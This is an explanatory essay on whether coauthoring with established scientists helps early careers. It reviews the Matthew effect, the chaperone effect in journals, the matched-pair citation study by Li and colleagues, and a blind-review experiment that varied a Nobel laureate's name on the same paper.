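# Coauthoring with established researchers and the chaperone effect on early careers

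## Why a newcomer's first coauthors might matter

A newcomer's early papers usually have a more senior coauthor, and careers differ a good deal depending on who that person is. In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) found that junior researchers who wrote even one paper with a top scientist collected more citations over a twenty-year career than peers with similar early records. They defined junior researchers as those in the first three years after a first publication, and top scientists as the 5 percent most cited in a discipline in a given year. A related pattern in selective journals is called the chaperone effect. People who appear in such a journal for the first time as last author, the place many sciences reserve for the senior person, tend to have published there before in a junior position, more often than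 they would if author order were random.

There are three competing explanations. A well-known coauthor may get the newcomer's work a better reception than it would get alone. The senior researcher may teach the newcomer something. Or senior researchers may be good at spotting and attracting newcomers who would have succeeded anyway. Universities and funders spend money on the assumption that contact with leading researchers advances careers. So do fellowships in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These fellowships pair each newcomer with an established researcher for some months. If a fellowship only picks people who would have flourished without it, its alumni will look impressive even though it did nothing for them.

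### How to read an author list

In most laboratory sciences, the order of the names shows what each author did. The first author, often a doctoral student, did most of the work, and the last author supervised it and usually runs the laboratory. People in the middle contributed less, or did something specialised. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), a study of careers in computer science, describes the same convention in that field, along with an alphabetical one that parts of the field borrowed from mathematics. Of the 5,622 journals and conferences in its data, 630 had alphabetical author lists significantly more often than expected by chance.

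The convention does seem to track labour. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimated each author's share of the writing from macros, the shorthand commands that people define in the typesetting language LaTeX. Across 76,749 computer science papers, the estimated share fell strongly from the first name to the last. Across 1,194 economics papers, where alphabetical order is usual, it was nearly flat. A supervisor who supplied the idea but never touched the file would score low on this measure, so it is weak evidence of who did the thinking.

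Mathematicians mostly don't rank coauthors. The American Mathematical Society explains in *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) that ideas in joint work come from discussions among all the partners, so assigning them to individuals is often meaningless. Almost 60 percent of joint papers from 2009 to 2013 listed their authors alphabetically. A mathematician whose surname comes late in the alphabet can therefore write many good papers and never be listed first. According to the society, scholars in other fields often misunderstand the custom, sometimes at the expense of young mathematicians.

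Alphabetical order also arises by chance, half the time with two authors and one time in six with three. Waltman's *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (2012) examined 19.6 million multi-author publications, and later studies have adopted its correction for chance. In fundamental physics, according to *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025), 79 percent of two-author papers are alphabetical, which implies that a little over half of two-author papers are alphabetical on purpose. Even there, the last author had the longer career in 54 percent of two-author papers and the first author in only 40 percent. Elsewhere in the natural sciences, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compared real author lists with randomly shuffled copies and concluded that only 1.58 percent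 of papers in the disciplines it covered used alphabetical order deliberately. Studies of careers therefore treat the last author as the leader of the team, an assumption that mostly works.

Machine learning papers follow the first/last convention, but often use an asterisk to mark two or more people as equal contributors or joint first authors, and sometimes others as joint supervisors. *Every Author as First Author* (2023), which proposes printing all the names on top of one another, points out that later papers mentioning the work in their text still usually give only the first surname. Some researchers would also use author order to help a colleague's career. *Authorship ethics* (2021), a review of surveys, reports that 86 percent of respondents in one survey wanted names in decreasing order of contribution, while 32 percent in another would have given first place to whoever needed it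 for career advancement, such as a research student. First authorship is therefore good evidence of who did the work, but it may have been given to help someone's career.

### The Matthew effect

The idea that early advantages compound in science has a standard source. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drew on interviews that his colleague Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. The laureates kept telling her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. (He later conceded that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been his coauthor.)

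Merton saw the misallocated credit as part of a wider principle, cumulative advantage. Recognition brings money, equipment and good students, which make further recognition more likely. Six American universities, for example, produced 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69 percent of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton argued that initial advantages in trained capacity, position and resources lead to further ones, so that gaps widen until some opposing process dampens them. The initial advantage need not reflect merit, since he allowed that a young scientist might stand out through ability or chance and the same process would begin either way.

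The idea that gaps between scientists widen over a career is famous, but the evidence for it is mixed. Merton cites a comparison by Paul Allison and John Stewart of some two thousand American scientists of different career ages, in which inequality in both publications and citations was greater among the older groups. When Allison and other colleagues later followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time, they found that inequality grew in publications but not in citations, and they could not explain the difference.

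If advantages compound, the first few years deserve special attention. Merton argued that institutions reward people who do well early and so lose an unknown number who would have done well later. In a sample of university physicists that deliberately over-represented eminent ones, only five of the thirty who had started slowly ever became highly productive. A well-known coauthor is one of the few large advantages that someone with two papers can have.

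### Laureates who trained laureates

Zuckerman's research also supplied the most quoted evidence that it matters whom one works with. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked when young under a total of 46 other Nobel prize winners. Her book *Scientific Elite*, reissued by Routledge in 1995, covered every American who won between 1907 and 1972 and put the count at 48 of 92. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's blog essay *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, a newer analysis in the journal *Nature* found that 702 of 736 laureates belong to a single academic family, connected by mentoring ties. A single tie is enough to join two large families into one, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds.

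All of these counts start from the winners and leave out the people who worked under a laureate and won nothing, so they can't show how much the apprenticeship raised anyone's chances. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) has the same gap. It found that over 95 percent of prominent researchers had at least one of four early advantages, including coauthorship with other prominent researchers. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) comes closer to the right comparison for the economics prize by setting winners against candidates who could have won. Among economists worthy of the prize, having studied under a laureate lowered the probability of winning, although it presumably raised the chance of being considered. A remarkable number of students won before their professors did.

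### Why studies count citations

Nobel prizes are too rare to be much use in studying ordinary careers, so most studies count citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper. Li and colleagues explain that citations are practical to use because databases record them consistently across disciplines and institutions already use them to rank scholars and decide promotions, "despite considerable controversy". In that sense, citations are part of academic success, whether or not they reflect quality.

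Citations are unevenly spread. In figures Merton quotes for some nineteen million articles from 1961 to 1980, 0.3 percent of the articles were cited more than a hundred times, and 58 percent of those with any citations had exactly one. A group of scientists' average citation count can therefore depend heavily on a few papers.

A coauthor's fame may also affect how often a paper is cited. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in the same issue of a journal, alternating the order of their names. They had collaborated on all of the work. The paper with Lewontin first drew about 525 citations and the paper with Hubby first about 310. They thought this was because population geneticists, the intended readers, already knew Lewontin and had barely heard of Hubby. One paper gave a method and the other its application, which could also account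 for some of the difference. But if readers cite known names more readily, a study that measures success in citations will partly measure how well known a person's coauthors are.

### Three explanations

Borrowed credibility is the better reception a newcomer's work gets solely because a known name appears beside it. Merton retells a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name was somehow left off a manuscript. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merits in it after learning who had written it. Names also matter after publication because readers have limited attention. In a 1960s survey of American psychologists, authors' identity accounted for between 15 and 23 percent of readers' choices of what to read.

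A training effect is an improvement in the newcomer's own skill, taste or tacit knowledge that comes from working with the senior person. The laureates Zuckerman interviewed insisted that they had benefited in this way. They valued their masters less for technique than for a sense of which problems were worth working on; one recalled a chemist who "led me to look for important things, whenever possible". But these are the recollections of successful scientists, and a student who learned nothing from a famous chemist was unlikely to be interviewed.

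Selection means that people who would have succeeded anyway end up working with top scientists. Zuckerman described "bilateral associative selection," in which masters look for gifted apprentices while ambitious apprentices look for masters. *Social stratification in science* (Bukodi et al., 2024) found the same process in two case studies from Cambridge. Merton's figures suggest that strong institutions choose well, since the twelve leading American universities kept 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained and only 28 percent of their other PhDs. Staying at one of these universities may also have helped people win the prize.

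A senior coauthor can improve a paper directly, by rewriting it or paying for a better experiment, and the newcomer may learn nothing from that. This help is hard to distinguish from training until the newcomer writes a paper without it.

### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations account for why people with eminent early coauthors do better, but they imply different outcomes when circumstances remove one part of the collaboration.

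When a journal hides authors' names from its reviewers, a newcomer should get no advantage at review from a coauthor's credibility, though the advantage may return once the paper is in print. A better-trained or more gifted newcomer still submits a better paper. Hiding names therefore isolates the effect of credibility but does not separate training from selection.

A newcomer's later papers without the senior coauthor are only a limited test of why first coauthors might matter. Borrowed credibility should fade on those papers, while skill and talent should remain. If training matters, longer collaborations should have larger lasting effects, but selection would produce the same pattern if senior researchers keep their best students longest, as they probably do. Newcomers also choose when to start publishing without the senior researcher, and the most capable may do so first.

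Researchers can compare explanations for the chaperone effect by studying newcomers whose senior coauthor dies or leaves for reasons unconnected with them, since the newcomer neither chooses the loss nor becomes less talented because of it. If the effect comes only from senior scientists selecting talented newcomers, the newcomer's later work should not change. If it comes from the senior scientist's credibility, the newcomer's new papers should lose that benefit at once. If it comes from training, the newcomer should keep what they have already learned but miss the rest, so the loss should be greatest for those at the start of the collaboration.

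A fair lottery for places to work with established researchers would be the cleanest test. Winners and losers would be equally promising on average, so any lasting difference between them would have to come from the collaboration rather than from selection. Judging both groups' later work without names would then show how much of that difference was in the quality of the work.

| Case | Borrowed credibility | Training | Selection |
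|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers cannot see the senior name | Advantage vanishes at review | Advantage stays | Advantage stays |
| Newcomer later publishes without the senior person | Advantage fades on the new papers | Advantage stays, and is larger after a longer collaboration | Advantage stays, whatever the length of the collaboration |
| Senior person dies or leaves | New papers lose support at once | Newcomer keeps past learning and loses the rest | No change |
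| Chance decides who enters the collaboration | Winners do better where readers can see the name | Winners do better, even on work judged without names | Winners and losers do equally well |

The table presents each explanation as if it acted alone, but real careers surely mix them. One can also lead to another through cumulative advantage. If a famous coauthor's name helps a newcomer get into a good laboratory, the newcomer will learn things there and still know them after the two stop publishing together. A lasting advantage is therefore weak evidence for training unless other evidence rules out a lucky start.

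### Counterfactuals and matched pairs

Famous laboratories seldom choose their members at random, so researchers studying the effect of early coauthors have to compare newcomers who otherwise look similar. For example, two invented chemists, Ana and Ben, start publishing in the same year at universities of similar standing. After three years, each has three papers and four citations, but one of Ana's papers has a top scientist as a coauthor and none of Ben's does. After twenty years, Ana has 300 citations and Ben has 240.

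The effect of the collaboration on Ana is the difference between her 300 citations and the number she would have had without that one paper. This second number is her counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Li and colleagues, in *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019), the preprint of their study, describe the ideal as following one researcher through two parallel careers, identical except for the paper with the top scientist. A matched pair uses Ben in place of the missing Ana. If her counterfactual happened to be 280, the gap between them would divide like this:

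300 − 240 = (300 − 280) + (280 − 240)

If Ana would have had 280 citations without the collaboration, 20 of the 60 citations separating her from Ben would be its effect, and the other 40 would reflect a difference that was there from the start. If she would have had 240, the collaboration would account for the whole gap. The observed data would be the same in both cases.

Averaging over hundreds of pairs evens out luck, since Ben's bad year cancels against someone else's, but it doesn't remove a difference that runs the same way in every pair. If top scientists choose students who ask better questions, then Ana asked better questions than Ben before she met anyone famous, and you can't see that from three papers and four citations. Random assignment in a drug trial balances even unrecorded traits, whereas matching can balance only those in the database.

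## What the two founding studies measured

Much of the evidence on early coauthors comes from two studies published eleven months apart. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, examined who becomes last author in a given journal. Li and colleagues followed individual researchers for twenty years and counted their citations. Later papers cite the two studies together, but the studies define the senior person differently and measure different outcomes. Li and colleagues come closer to asking what an individual newcomer gains from a particular coauthor.

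### Twenty-year careers in four disciplines

Li and colleagues used the Web of Science, a database of papers and the citations between them. They took research articles and reviews published since 1970 in nine American Physical Society journals, 42 American Chemical Society journals, and 112 cell biology and neuroscience journals with at least 10,000 citations each. They then kept authors whose careers began between 1980 and 1998 and lasted at least twenty years, and who published at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. This left 22,601 people: 3,176 cell biologists, 6,304 chemists, 6,439 neuroscientists and 6,682 physicists.

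The three-year junior period is about as long as a doctorate, and using five years instead gave similar results. More than 95 percent of scientists who entered the top 5 percent stayed there until the end of their careers.

In their first three years, 15,495 of the researchers wrote nothing with a top scientist, 4,573 wrote with one and 2,533 with more than one. Twenty years into their careers, 24.8 percent of the whole pool were top scientists themselves, about five times the share in a whole discipline, because the pool leaves out everyone with a short or sparse publication record. *Marrying up in co-authorship helps young scientists rise to top* (Bothwell, 2019) reports that the share was 19.1 percent for juniors with no early top coauthors, 32.5 percent for those with one and 45.3 percent for those with several.

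These raw shares reflect both the coauthor's influence and other differences between the groups. Juniors at prestigious institutions were more likely to write with a top scientist and also more likely to become one. But when Li and colleagues divided the pool into fifths by institutional prestige, a gap remained in every fifth. Juniors with a top coauthor did better than the 24.8 percent average even in the least prestigious fifth, while those without one did worse than average in all but the most prestigious.

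Li and colleagues also ranked juniors against others who started in the same discipline and year, and identified the top tenth for prestige, papers published and citations received in the first three years. At least 70 percent of the pool must have been outside the top tenth on every measure. In this group, 15.7 percent of the juniors without a top coauthor became top scientists, compared with 27.2 percent of those with one. Juniors in the top tenth on all three measures became top scientists more than three-quarters of the time, and having a top coauthor made no difference for them.

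Li and colleagues suggest that these best starters were already on their way to success. Another possible reason is that some juniors reached the top tenth for citations because of a paper they wrote with a top scientist. The coauthor's influence would then partly determine who is in the top tenth, so comparisons within that group would show less of it.

Some of the 11.5-point gap between the 15.7 and 27.2 percent figures would probably exist even if the top coauthors had done nothing for the juniors. The group outside every top tenth includes both people who narrowly missed all three cutoffs and people near the bottom on all three, and juniors with a top coauthor were probably closer to the cutoffs on average.

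### How the matching worked

Li and colleagues formed matched pairs of juniors. They first excluded those with more than ten citations in the first three years, reasoning that less cited people had the most to gain. This left 18,978 people, or 84 percent of the pool.

They then used propensity score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone receives a treatment, given the traits on record. The treatment in this case is a paper with a top scientist, and the traits are institutional prestige, number of papers and number of citations. Researchers usually estimate the score with a logistic regression:

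ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × prestige + b₂ × papers + b₃ × citations

In this equation, p is the probability that a junior researcher coauthors with a top scientist in their first three years, and researchers fit a and the three b values to the data. They then match each junior who did coauthor with a top scientist to one who did not but has about the same score.

Matching people on one number is much easier than matching them on three. The method works because, among people with the same score, prestige, papers and citations no longer help to predict who had the top coauthor. It makes the two groups alike on average, but the two people in a pair may look quite different. Someone with two papers from a famous institution could be matched with someone with five papers from an obscure one if both had a 30 percent chance of a top coauthor.

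None of the three matching traits differed significantly between the groups in any discipline. In physics, for example, juniors with a top coauthor averaged 3.35 papers and 4.22 early citations, and their partners averaged 3.25 and 4.19. Li and colleagues formed 4,875 pairs in all and compared the two members of each pair over the following years. The last two rows of the table come from their preprint.

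| | Cell biology | Chemistry | Neuroscience | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 468 | 1,443 | 1,602 | 1,362 |
| Average citations over 20 years, early top coauthor | 362 | 301 | 383 | 394 |
| Average citations over 20 years, no early top coauthor | 282 | 246 | 326 | 288 |
| Gap | 28% | 22% | 18% | 37% |
| Average citations per paper from years 4–20, early top coauthor | 14.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
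| Average citations per paper from years 4–20, no early top coauthor | 11.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Pairs in which the junior with the top coauthor had more total citations | 57.5% | 56.3% | 58.4% | 61.2% |
| Pairs in which that junior had more citations per later paper | 48.1% | 52.3% | 48.4% | 56.0% |

The gap in total citations was widest in physics and narrowest in neuroscience. Without the papers from the first three years, the gap is nearly the same, ranging from 15 percent in neuroscience to 38 percent in physics, so the early joint papers can't account for it.

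The advantage was less consistent than the averages make it look. The junior researcher who had written with a top scientist had more total citations in 56 to 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if a top coauthor made no difference, so roughly two in five did worse than a partner who had never had one.

In cell biology and neuroscience, juniors with an early top coauthor had more citations per later paper than their counterparts in only about half the pairs, although the averages differed by more than 20 percent. A few very highly cited researchers can raise an average like this while the typical junior gains nothing per paper, so the typical advantage in those two disciplines probably came from writing more papers. However, the published article also reports a test based on ranks, which a few extreme values can't sway, and it found a difference in citations per paper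 in all four disciplines. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the claim that an early top coauthor goes with better-cited papers is safest in physics, where they agree.

From year 4 to year 20, juniors with an early top coauthor wrote with 1.3 to 1.7 times as many different top scientists as their matched peers did, not counting top coauthors from the first three years. Li and colleagues see this as the mechanism by which the early advantage grows, much like Merton's cumulative advantage. But productive people also attract collaborators. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) concludes that some of the structure of scientific collaboration appears to follow from productivity, although its design reduces each career to two totals and can't show which came first.

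Li and colleagues checked whether the advantage depended on continuing to write with top scientists. Among juniors outside every top tenth, those with an early top coauthor still received more citations per paper on work that included no top scientist. *Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) found that in physics journals, early collaborators of a much smaller elite lost much of their lead when the joint papers were excluded.

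### Problems that could shrink or inflate the gap

Only people who had published for twenty years were eligible for the study, and most scientists don't publish for that long. In *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries. About 58 percent of those who started in 2010 had stopped publishing within nine years, according to their figures as quoted by the news site Technology Networks. Weihua Li, the first author of the 2019 study, later worked with a different team on *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which found that even among researchers with at least three papers in their first five years, only 20.6 percent of men and 15.7 percent of women were still publishing by year 15.

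Scientists who stay in research aren't typical of those who start. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that authors of higher ability have longer publishing careers. This can distort a comparison of juniors with and without top coauthors. Suppose ten strong juniors with a top coauthor and ten without one would stay in science regardless, and each collects 400 citations. Suppose top coauthors also help five weaker juniors stay, and these collect 200 each. The survivors with a top coauthor then average (10 × 400 + 5 × 200) / 15, or about 333 citations, against 400 for the others, so the top coauthors appear to have done harm even though they kept five people in science. If early top coauthors do keep people in science, a study of survivors will probably understate their value.

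Matching on early citations can have the same effect. The first three years include the paper with the top scientist, and a well-known name may bring that paper extra citations. If a junior has four citations, two of them because of the coauthor's name, the method pairs this junior with someone who earned all four unaided and is therefore probably stronger. The limit of ten early citations has a similar effect because it removes juniors whose joint paper was an immediate success.

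Coauthoring with a top scientist can also raise a junior researcher's own score for institutional prestige. Li and colleagues scored an institution by the square root of the number of papers its researchers had published in a list of selective journals since 1970. A paper's score was the average over its authors' institutions, and a researcher's score was the average over their papers. If a junior at a university with a score of 10 writes one paper with a local colleague and another with a top scientist at a university with a score of 40, the papers score 10 and 25, and the junior scores 17.5. Matching then compares this junior with people whose own university may be considerably more prestigious than the junior's.

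This scoring also makes it harder to interpret the study's best-known advice, that juniors at less prestigious institutions have the most to gain. A low score means that a junior's coauthors worked at modest places too. The group with the largest relative gain, the juniors outside every top tenth, also includes people at very good universities that fall below the top tenth for prestige.

The problems with survival, early citations and prestige would mostly make the measured gap too small, but others, such as team size, would make it too large. Juniors who write with many people are more likely to have a top scientist among them. If coauthors came at random and one in twenty were a top scientist, a junior with two coauthors would have about a 10 percent chance of including one, and a junior with ten would have a 40 percent chance. Large teams may also help a career in other ways, since any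 coauthor might later cite the junior's work or offer a job. When Li and colleagues added the number of early coauthors to the matching, the results were mostly similar but statistically weaker in chemistry and neuroscience.

The subfield may matter more. Li and colleagues defined top scientists across a whole discipline, but citation counts vary widely between subfields. Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Census of Physics*, found that the most productive 5 percent of researchers averaged over 7,000 citations in high-energy physics and fewer than 1,000 in interdisciplinary physics. A student who joins a heavily cited subfield is more likely to write with someone in the top 5 percent of all physicists, and will also tend to collect more citations over the next twenty years, whoever the coauthors are. Matching on three years of papers and citations would account for only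 part of this advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data did not let them analyze subfields separately.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that top scientists might attract the best students, which they call "an ineradicable confounding factor". They still consider the collaboration itself the most plausible cause because the results were so systematic. This is a weak reason, since the gap would be just as systematic if top scientists picked promising students in all four disciplines. Consistency across disciplines makes it unlikely that the finding is a fluke, but it doesn't help decide between the two explanations. Studies of advisers address selection more directly.

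### How large the advantage is

Li and colleagues give a second estimate, which looks much smaller than the first. It compares odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For juniors outside every top tenth, the odds of becoming a top scientist were 0.374 (0.272 / 0.728) with a top coauthor and 0.186 (0.157 / 0.843) without one, a ratio of 2.0.

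They also ran a logistic regression in each discipline to predict who would be a top scientist in year 20, controlling for prestige, papers and citations from the first three years. The odds ratios for an early top coauthor were 1.19 in cell biology, 1.15 in chemistry and 1.14 in both neuroscience and physics. Ratios of this size would raise a junior researcher's chance from 15.7 percent to about 18 percent, rather than to the 27.2 percent in the raw comparison.

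How much smaller the advantage is depends on whether Li and colleagues standardised the top-coauthor variable, which the article does not state. Researchers often standardise variables before a regression to compare quantities measured in different units, and an odds ratio then describes a change of one standard deviation. The article calls the top-coauthor variable binary, which suggests a simple comparison between having a top coauthor and not having one.

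If they did, one can convert the ratios. About 31 percent of the pool had an early top coauthor, so the standard deviation of that yes-or-no variable is √(0.31 × 0.69), or about 0.46. Going from no to yes is a change of a little over two standard deviations, so the odds ratios become roughly 1.3 to 1.5, and a 15.7 percent chance would rise to 20 or 21 percent. Either way, most of the raw gap disappears once the regression controls for how well the juniors had started.

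The two estimates cover slightly different people. The regressions appear to include the whole pool, and the best starters, for whom a top coauthor made no difference, would lower the ratio. Holding early citations constant also removes any effect the top coauthor had on those citations. The true effect could therefore be larger than the regressions suggest, but the often quoted near-doubling, from 15.7 to 27.2 percent, is a poor estimate of how much one paper with a top scientist affects a career.

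### Last authors and the journals they publish in

Sekara and colleagues started from a question scientists often ask one another, whether someone can publish in *Nature* without having published there before. They examined 6.1 million papers from 1960 to 2012 in 386 journals that covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, medicine and biology, and included the multidisciplinary *Nature*, *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*).

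They classified the last author of every paper by that person's history in the same journal. A new last author had never published there, a chaperoned one had published there but never as last author, and an established one had been last author there before. F. J. Weissing, for example, was a new last author when he first published in *Nature* in 1999. He was established by 2007, when he was last author of a second paper there. O. Leimar, a coauthor of the 2007 paper, was last author of a *Nature* paper the following year and so counted as chaperoned.

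For each journal, Sekara and colleagues then calculated a ratio:

c = chaperoned last authors / new last authors

Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers in a year, and 40 of the last authors are new, 20 are chaperoned and 40 are established. Then c, the ratio of chaperoned to new authors, is 20 / 40 = 0.5. The ratio excludes established authors.

One can't tell from c alone whether 0.5 is high. In a journal where papers have many authors, a lot of people will have appeared in the middle of a list, and some of them will later appear at the end by luck. Sekara and colleagues therefore shuffled the names on every paper at random and calculated the ratio again. Shuffling changes the order but keeps the size of each team and the number of papers each person wrote. They divided the real ratio by the shuffled one:

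C = c / c(shuffled)

If shuffling the invented journal's author lists gives 0.3, then C = 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. Chaperoned last authors are two-thirds more common, relative to new ones, than they would be if author order were random. Sekara and colleagues say the chaperone effect occurs when C is reliably above 1.

| Journals | Average C |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.73 |
| Physics | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 1.01 |
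| Medicine | 1.21 |
| Biology | 1.41 |
| Multidisciplinary | 1.68 |

By this standard, chemistry journals show no chaperone effect on average, and physics and mathematics journals show a slight reverse effect. Sekara and colleagues think that alphabetical order partly explains the result for mathematics, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose everyone writes two papers in a journal, each with one randomly chosen partner. If names are in random order, half of the people are last on their first paper and a quarter are last only on their second, so c is 0.5. If names are in alphabetical order, half are still last on their first paper, but only a sixth are last only on their second, because people with late surnames tend to come last both times. Then c is one-third and C is 0.67, close to the real value for mathematics, even though experience has no effect on the order of names.

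Ordinary career progression can also raise C above 1. In biology, the last author usually runs the laboratory, so anyone who stays in one specialty and keeps writing for its journals will appear in a junior position before appearing last. Shuffling destroys this sequence, so C rises above 1 even if the journal treats newcomers like everyone else. Career progression is a weaker explanation for the multidisciplinary journals' value of 1.68, because their mixture of biology, physics and chemistry should give a value below biology's 1.41.

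### Experience in *Nature*

Sekara and colleagues found that the share of *Nature* papers with a newcomer as last author dropped substantially over the last ten years of their data. The share with chaperoned last authors stayed between a tenth and a fifth and grew only slightly. Most of the share that newcomers lost must therefore have gone to people who had already been last author there.

Some of the decline may come from how Sekara and colleagues identified people. They reduced every name to a surname and initials, so all the J. Smiths in a journal became one person. They expected few mistakes, since two people would need to share a name and publish in the same journal, and therefore in the same field. That assumption is less safe for *Nature*, which covers every field, than for a specialised journal. A newcomer called Y. Wang could easily be mistaken for an earlier Y. Wang and count as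 chaperoned or established. Such mistakes will become more common as author lists grow longer. The shuffled lists contain them too, so C partly corrects for them, but the yearly shares are uncorrected.

They also estimated how likely a researcher is to become last author in a journal after publishing there in another author position. In *Nature*, the probability was about 10 percent after one earlier paper and nearly 20 percent after four. In *Physical Review D*, a specialised physics journal, it was 25 percent regardless of the number of earlier papers.

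This fits the idea that people learn to write for *Nature* by doing it. Sekara and colleagues describe the knowledge involved as mostly invisible to readers: how to frame a result for a broad audience, what tone to take in the cover letter, how to organise the supporting information and how to deal with editors. But people with four *Nature* papers have usually also spent time in a laboratory that publishes there often, and they may be better scientists. *Physical Review D* isn't a good comparison either, because it publishes particle physics. Battiston and colleagues note that author lists in high-energy physics are usually alphabetical, so whether someone comes last may depend on their surname.

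In the five years after publication, *Nature* papers with new last authors received, on average, half as many citations as papers with chaperoned or established last authors. The chaperoned and established groups had indistinguishable citation counts. Sekara and colleagues had expected new last authors to do especially well in *Nature*, since an outsider's paper would presumably have to be exceptional to be accepted. The three multidisciplinary journals as a group showed the same citation pattern, while differences in specialised journals tended to be smaller.

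Established last authors did no better than chaperoned ones, who were leading their first *Nature* paper, so whatever matters seems to be in place after one earlier appearance in a junior position. It could be training, but chaperoned authors may also have come from well-known laboratories whose work people read and cite anyway. The comparison is also rough, because *Nature* publishes papers from both large fields that cite heavily and small ones that don't. If new last authors more often come from small fields, they will collect fewer citations even when their work is just as good.

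### What the chaperone effect leaves out

Sekara and colleagues had no data on rejected papers, so they could not calculate anyone's chance of acceptance. In the invented journal with 40 new and 20 chaperoned last authors, both groups would have had a 4 percent chance if new authors had submitted 1,000 papers and chaperoned authors 500. If chaperoned authors had submitted only 200, their chance would have been 10 percent. The published papers, and therefore c, would be the same in both cases. Shuffling only rearranges names on papers that the journal accepted, so C has the same limitation. New last authors may be rare in *Nature* because editors turn them down, or because people who have never published there seldom try. Experiments that hide authors' names from reviewers come closer to separating these possibilities.

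A chaperone also does not have to be eminent. Someone counts as chaperoned after publishing one earlier paper in the journal in any author position except last, even twentieth of forty. The last author of that earlier paper might also have been new to the journal, and might have had little to do with the person being counted. Li and colleagues required a coauthor from the top 5 percent of a discipline, but that coauthor could appear anywhere in the author list. A junior researcher could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

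Sekara and colleagues acknowledge that good protégés tend to find good mentors, that many young authors leave science, and that they did not design the study to answer deeper questions about mentoring. They still conclude that junior scientists learn from senior colleagues how to publish in certain journals. Their data are consistent with that, but also with *Nature* repeatedly publishing papers from the same successful laboratories and from people who leave them to start their own.

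Finally, Sekara and colleagues measure the chaperone effect in journals, not in entry to a field. Battiston and colleagues use the same term for the share of physicists who wrote their first paper in a subfield with someone who had already published in it. That share averaged 82 percent across subfields and was over 90 percent in high-energy, nuclear and condensed matter physics. By Sekara and colleagues' measure, physics journals have a C of 0.91 and no chaperone effect. Newcomers to nuclear physics nearly always write their first paper in it with someone who has already published there, but they do not seem to need to publish in a physics journal as a junior author before appearing in it as last author.

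## The case that a known name lends credibility

People who evaluate research have far more of it than they can judge for themselves. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 18,906 papers that went to reviewers at a single machine learning conference, ICLR 2026. Even careful reading often leaves a paper's quality unclear. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that when pairs of reviewers at a computer science conference scored the same papers without knowing who had written them, the correlation between their scores was only 0.38.

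Those who favour the credibility explanation think reviewers, readers and hiring committees judge work partly by the names on it. A known name gets a paper more attention and more benefit of the doubt, and a newcomer on the same author list shares in both. The best evidence comes from experiments in which the paper stays the same and only the visible name changes.

### One manuscript under three names

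Vernon Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar in 2021. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42 citations. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, Inoua was Smith's former PhD student. The two wrote a finance paper, which a journal sent out for review as part of an experiment that they and four colleagues describe in *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022).

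The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw Smith's name, some saw Inoua's and some saw none. Huber and colleagues randomly assigned each institution one of these versions, so that coworkers would not discover the differences, and kept the paper off the internet until they had finished. Some invitations named the author, while others left any name to appear only on the manuscript. The journal received 534 reports.

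| Name shown | Agreed to review when the invitation showed this | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 30.7% | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 38.5% | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The last two columns cover only the 313 reviewers who had received anonymous invitations, so Smith's name can't have helped by attracting more generous reviewers. Compared with no name, his name lowered the share of reviewers recommending rejection by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. Avoiding rejection matters a great deal at this journal, because 93 percent of papers sent back for revision in the first round eventually appeared there.

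Smith's name also made people more willing to review the paper, while Inoua's made no significant difference. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were more lenient than those who learned it later, and their penalty compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. A newcomer may therefore lose less than 17 points at a journal that names authors in its invitations, but Smith's advantage remained.

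Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a paper by a prominent researcher must be good. The reviewers are unlikely to have been doing a friend a favour, since few of them could have known Smith personally and he would never learn who they were.

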